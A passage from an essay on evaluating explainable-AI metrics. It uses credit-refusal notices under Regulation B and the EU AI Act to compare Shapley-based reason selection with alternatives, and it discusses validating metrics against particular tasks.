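3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference profile among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

The risk score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will not repay. A fall of 4 in this score divides the odds of default by about 55.

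In an invented example, an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning they have used most of their available credit. Together these add 4 to the risk score, but either one alone adds nothing. The applicant's missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley calculation averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Whichever of history and utilisation is added later contributes the full 4, so each averages 2.

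| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the two omitted factors would lower the score more than correcting either of the listed ones. Suppose the score is 3.5 above the limit for approval and the utilisation figure is a clerical error. Correcting the figure would be enough to get the loan, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

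Ranking factors by the right-hand column would work in this case but fail in others. The column counts the joint effect twice, so it adds up to 13.5, although the applicant's score is only 9.5 above the reference. Shanklin and colleagues also describe the opposite kind of interaction, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both get zero and the notice would mention neither.

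Another option is to choose the pair of factors whose joint correction lowers the score most, which amounts to scoring the notice by comprehensiveness. For this applicant, the best pair is missed payments plus either history or utilisation, which lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for the Shapley notice. This method also accounts for an either-or penalty, since correcting both factors removes it. But history and utilisation tie here, and a notice that named only one would hide that the other matters equally.

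A bank could also make its own procedure look better than it is. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is the same as choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of Faithfulness Correlation. If the bank chose factors this way and graded its notices with that variant, no other notice of the same length could score higher. Rawal and colleagues warned about this overlap between explainer and metric. A perfect score would not show whether applicants get the reasons they need.

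### What American notice rules settle

The rules for these notices are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and they exclude some tests. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that sounds sensible or predicts the decision is not enough if it wasn't part of the decision. For example, a district may closely match the group a model uses, even though the model doesn't use the district itself. AXE can give such a feature a high score, so it would be a poor check of a notice, though it may be useful for other purposes.

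The lender also must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A metric such as infidelity therefore measures the accuracy of something the notice does not have to contain, the exact size of each attribution.

The rules do not specify which reference an applicant's scores should be compared with. The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods as examples. Both name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, but one uses the average of people at or just above the passing score and the other uses the average of all applicants. The two methods can therefore give different reasons for the same applicant.

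| Reference | Average for history | Average for utilisation | Applicant's shortfalls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | 22 | 25 | 2 and 15 | Utilisation |
| All applicants | 45 | 30 | 25 and 20 | Credit history |

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the passing score, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and to show the applicant where the application fell short. This is a good argument based on the purpose of the notice, but the rules do not require such a reference. Nair and colleagues' procedure also allows one, although their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

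The rules also do not specify how to treat factors that act together, so they do not settle which of the two columns to use for the refused applicant. The purposes of the law do not settle it either. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their real grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances. Dividing a joint effect fairly may be suitable for explaining what was responsible for the decision, but someone looking for an error needs to know what would change the decision.

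In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. In April 2026 it published a rule removing the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Lenders must still send notices despite both changes.

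### Metrics validated for a task

Most uses of explanations have no official interpretation to consult. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers in a project, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of the explanations. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Twelve used quantitative metrics and four ran user studies. The most common reason for choosing an explainer was that it was easy to implement or well documented, ahead of popularity and well ahead of rigorous research.

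About three quarters nevertheless found the explanations moderately or very helpful. They may have been right, but people who had a good experience were probably more likely to answer, and many respondents had no reliable way to tell whether the explanations were correct.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat each metric as a hypothesis about one task. For example, if developers use explanations to find bugs, researchers should first test whether explanations with better stability scores help developers find more bugs. If they do, researchers can use the stability score as a cheaper substitute for some later user studies, but not all. If the score does not predict success at the task, they should stop using it for that purpose.

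By this standard, using the deletion test to choose heatmaps for forward simulation is not yet justified, because Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative correlation between deletion scores and how well heatmaps helped people predict the model's outputs. Their study had many participants, but the correlation still rested on few data points, which shows how much work validation takes.

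Passing such a test does not guarantee that a metric measures faithfulness. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps that ignored the classifier helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did, so a metric validated on that task might well reward both. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that their proposal does not fully solve this problem. They add that faithfulness, though usually required, may be unnecessary if a person only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output. An auditor or a refused applicant, however, needs a faithful explanation.

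A metric validated on existing explainers may also stop predicting success once developers train new explainers to score well on it, as Guo and colleagues did with ten metrics at once. Researchers would then have to validate the metric again with the new explainers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. Their survey does not establish that reason. About a third of respondents used metrics, and the others may have found them too slow or too hard to install, or may not have known about them.

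They also answer a more general objection, that explainable AI could advance through trial and error, as deep learning did long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see whether a new method predicted more accurately. Without an agreed measure of success, trial and error in explainable AI cannot show which attempts were improvements.

### Core benchmarks and metrics for each sector

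Seth and Sankarapu propose two layers of metrics. Standard benchmarks would measure qualities that everyone wants, such as fidelity, robustness and clarity, and each sector would add its own metrics. Healthcare metrics would prioritize detailed explanations with high confidence, and finance metrics would prioritize compliance, fairness and ease of auditing. They present this as a compromise with critics who argue that universal metrics are unrealistic because a single standard would fit both medical imaging and financial auditing badly. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want a universal benchmark either.

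The compromise works better for some core qualities than for others. Anyone can check whether an explainer returns the same answer when run twice. Fidelity is harder to test, because scoring it requires first deciding what an attribution means. That would bring the disagreement about universal metrics back into the core layer. A benchmark could avoid this with separate tests for slopes, contributions and sets of features that are enough to support a prediction, with each score labelled accordingly.

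Dividing the other layer by sector may also be a mistake. A single bank has developers who debug its model, auditors who check it for discrimination and applicants who want to know why they were refused. These groups have less in common with one another than the bank's auditors have with a hospital's auditors. The survey by Liao and colleagues offers some support for this, since the experts' ratings did not differ detectably between lending, medicine and the other applications. However, the survey averaged only seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

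Seth and Sankarapu also want metrics whose results nobody can influence through the settings. No removal test can strictly meet that demand, because someone must first choose a replacement value. A committee could fix the value for everyone, which would stop researchers from switching from noise to blurring. But any explainer whose own reference value matched the official one would have a permanent advantage.

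### What the EU AI Act asks for

Seth and Sankarapu expect reliable metrics to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and they read Article 13 as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable. The wording adopted in 2024 is more specific, requiring enough transparency for the organisation that uses a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86, which covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision ask that organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

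The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so both articles matter to a bank, but they call for different tests. For Article 13, the bank could check whether loan officers read the risk score correctly and notice when they should not rely on it. For Article 86, it would have to check whether an explanation covers the main elements of a particular refusal and whether the applicant can understand it. Neither article specifies a metric or a passing score, and the phrase "main elements", like "principal reasons", does not settle how to treat joint effects.

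Article 13 does not apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The law-firm note *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that some transparency duties began in August 2026, but these concern informing users and marking AI-generated content, not giving reasons for a prediction.

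Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the amended start dates and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so an applicant who was refused credit and asked for an explanation today might be told that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027.

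Official standards may eventually give more guidance on how to test explanations. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has approved for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerns quality management. Until others appear, a bank has to choose its own tests and be ready to defend them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of the 34 people gave compliance as a goal of their explanations.

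### Does the use narrow the choice?

For the refused loan, knowing how the explanation will be used rules out ratings of how plausible the reasons sound and metrics that accept a stand-in for the feature the model used. It also gives a reason to use a reference close to the passing score. Wickstrøm and colleagues had a weaker justification for the references they used with digits, since noise and blurring were both acceptable mainly because other researchers had used them.

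But the evaluator usually decides how to describe the use, and can choose a description that favours a particular test. A bank that prefers Shapley values can say its notices are meant to show what was responsible for a refusal. A critic can reply that they are meant to help applicants find errors. Both purposes are legitimate, and they favour different tests. Researchers can also choose which task they use to validate a metric, and if they try enough tasks, they will probably find one where the metric seems to work by chance.

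Outsiders can check a stated use against the facts, which they cannot do with a replacement value. They can find out who receives a notice and what those people do with it, but they have no similar way to find out whether blurring is the right way to remove part of a digit. This check is a safeguard only if the evaluator states the use before computing any scores, perhaps in an expanded version of the Evaluation Card.

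When several tests suit the use of an explanation, the evaluator can run all of them and examine the cases where they conflict. A bank could choose two reasons for each refused applicant by Shapley values, choose a second pair by the effect of correcting each factor alone, and count how often the pairs differ. If they differ for one applicant in a thousand, the choice of method hardly matters. If they differ for one in five, the bank needs a better defence of its method than that Shapley values add up correctly. The bank can also use the comparison to identify applicants whose notices may omit a reason they could act on.
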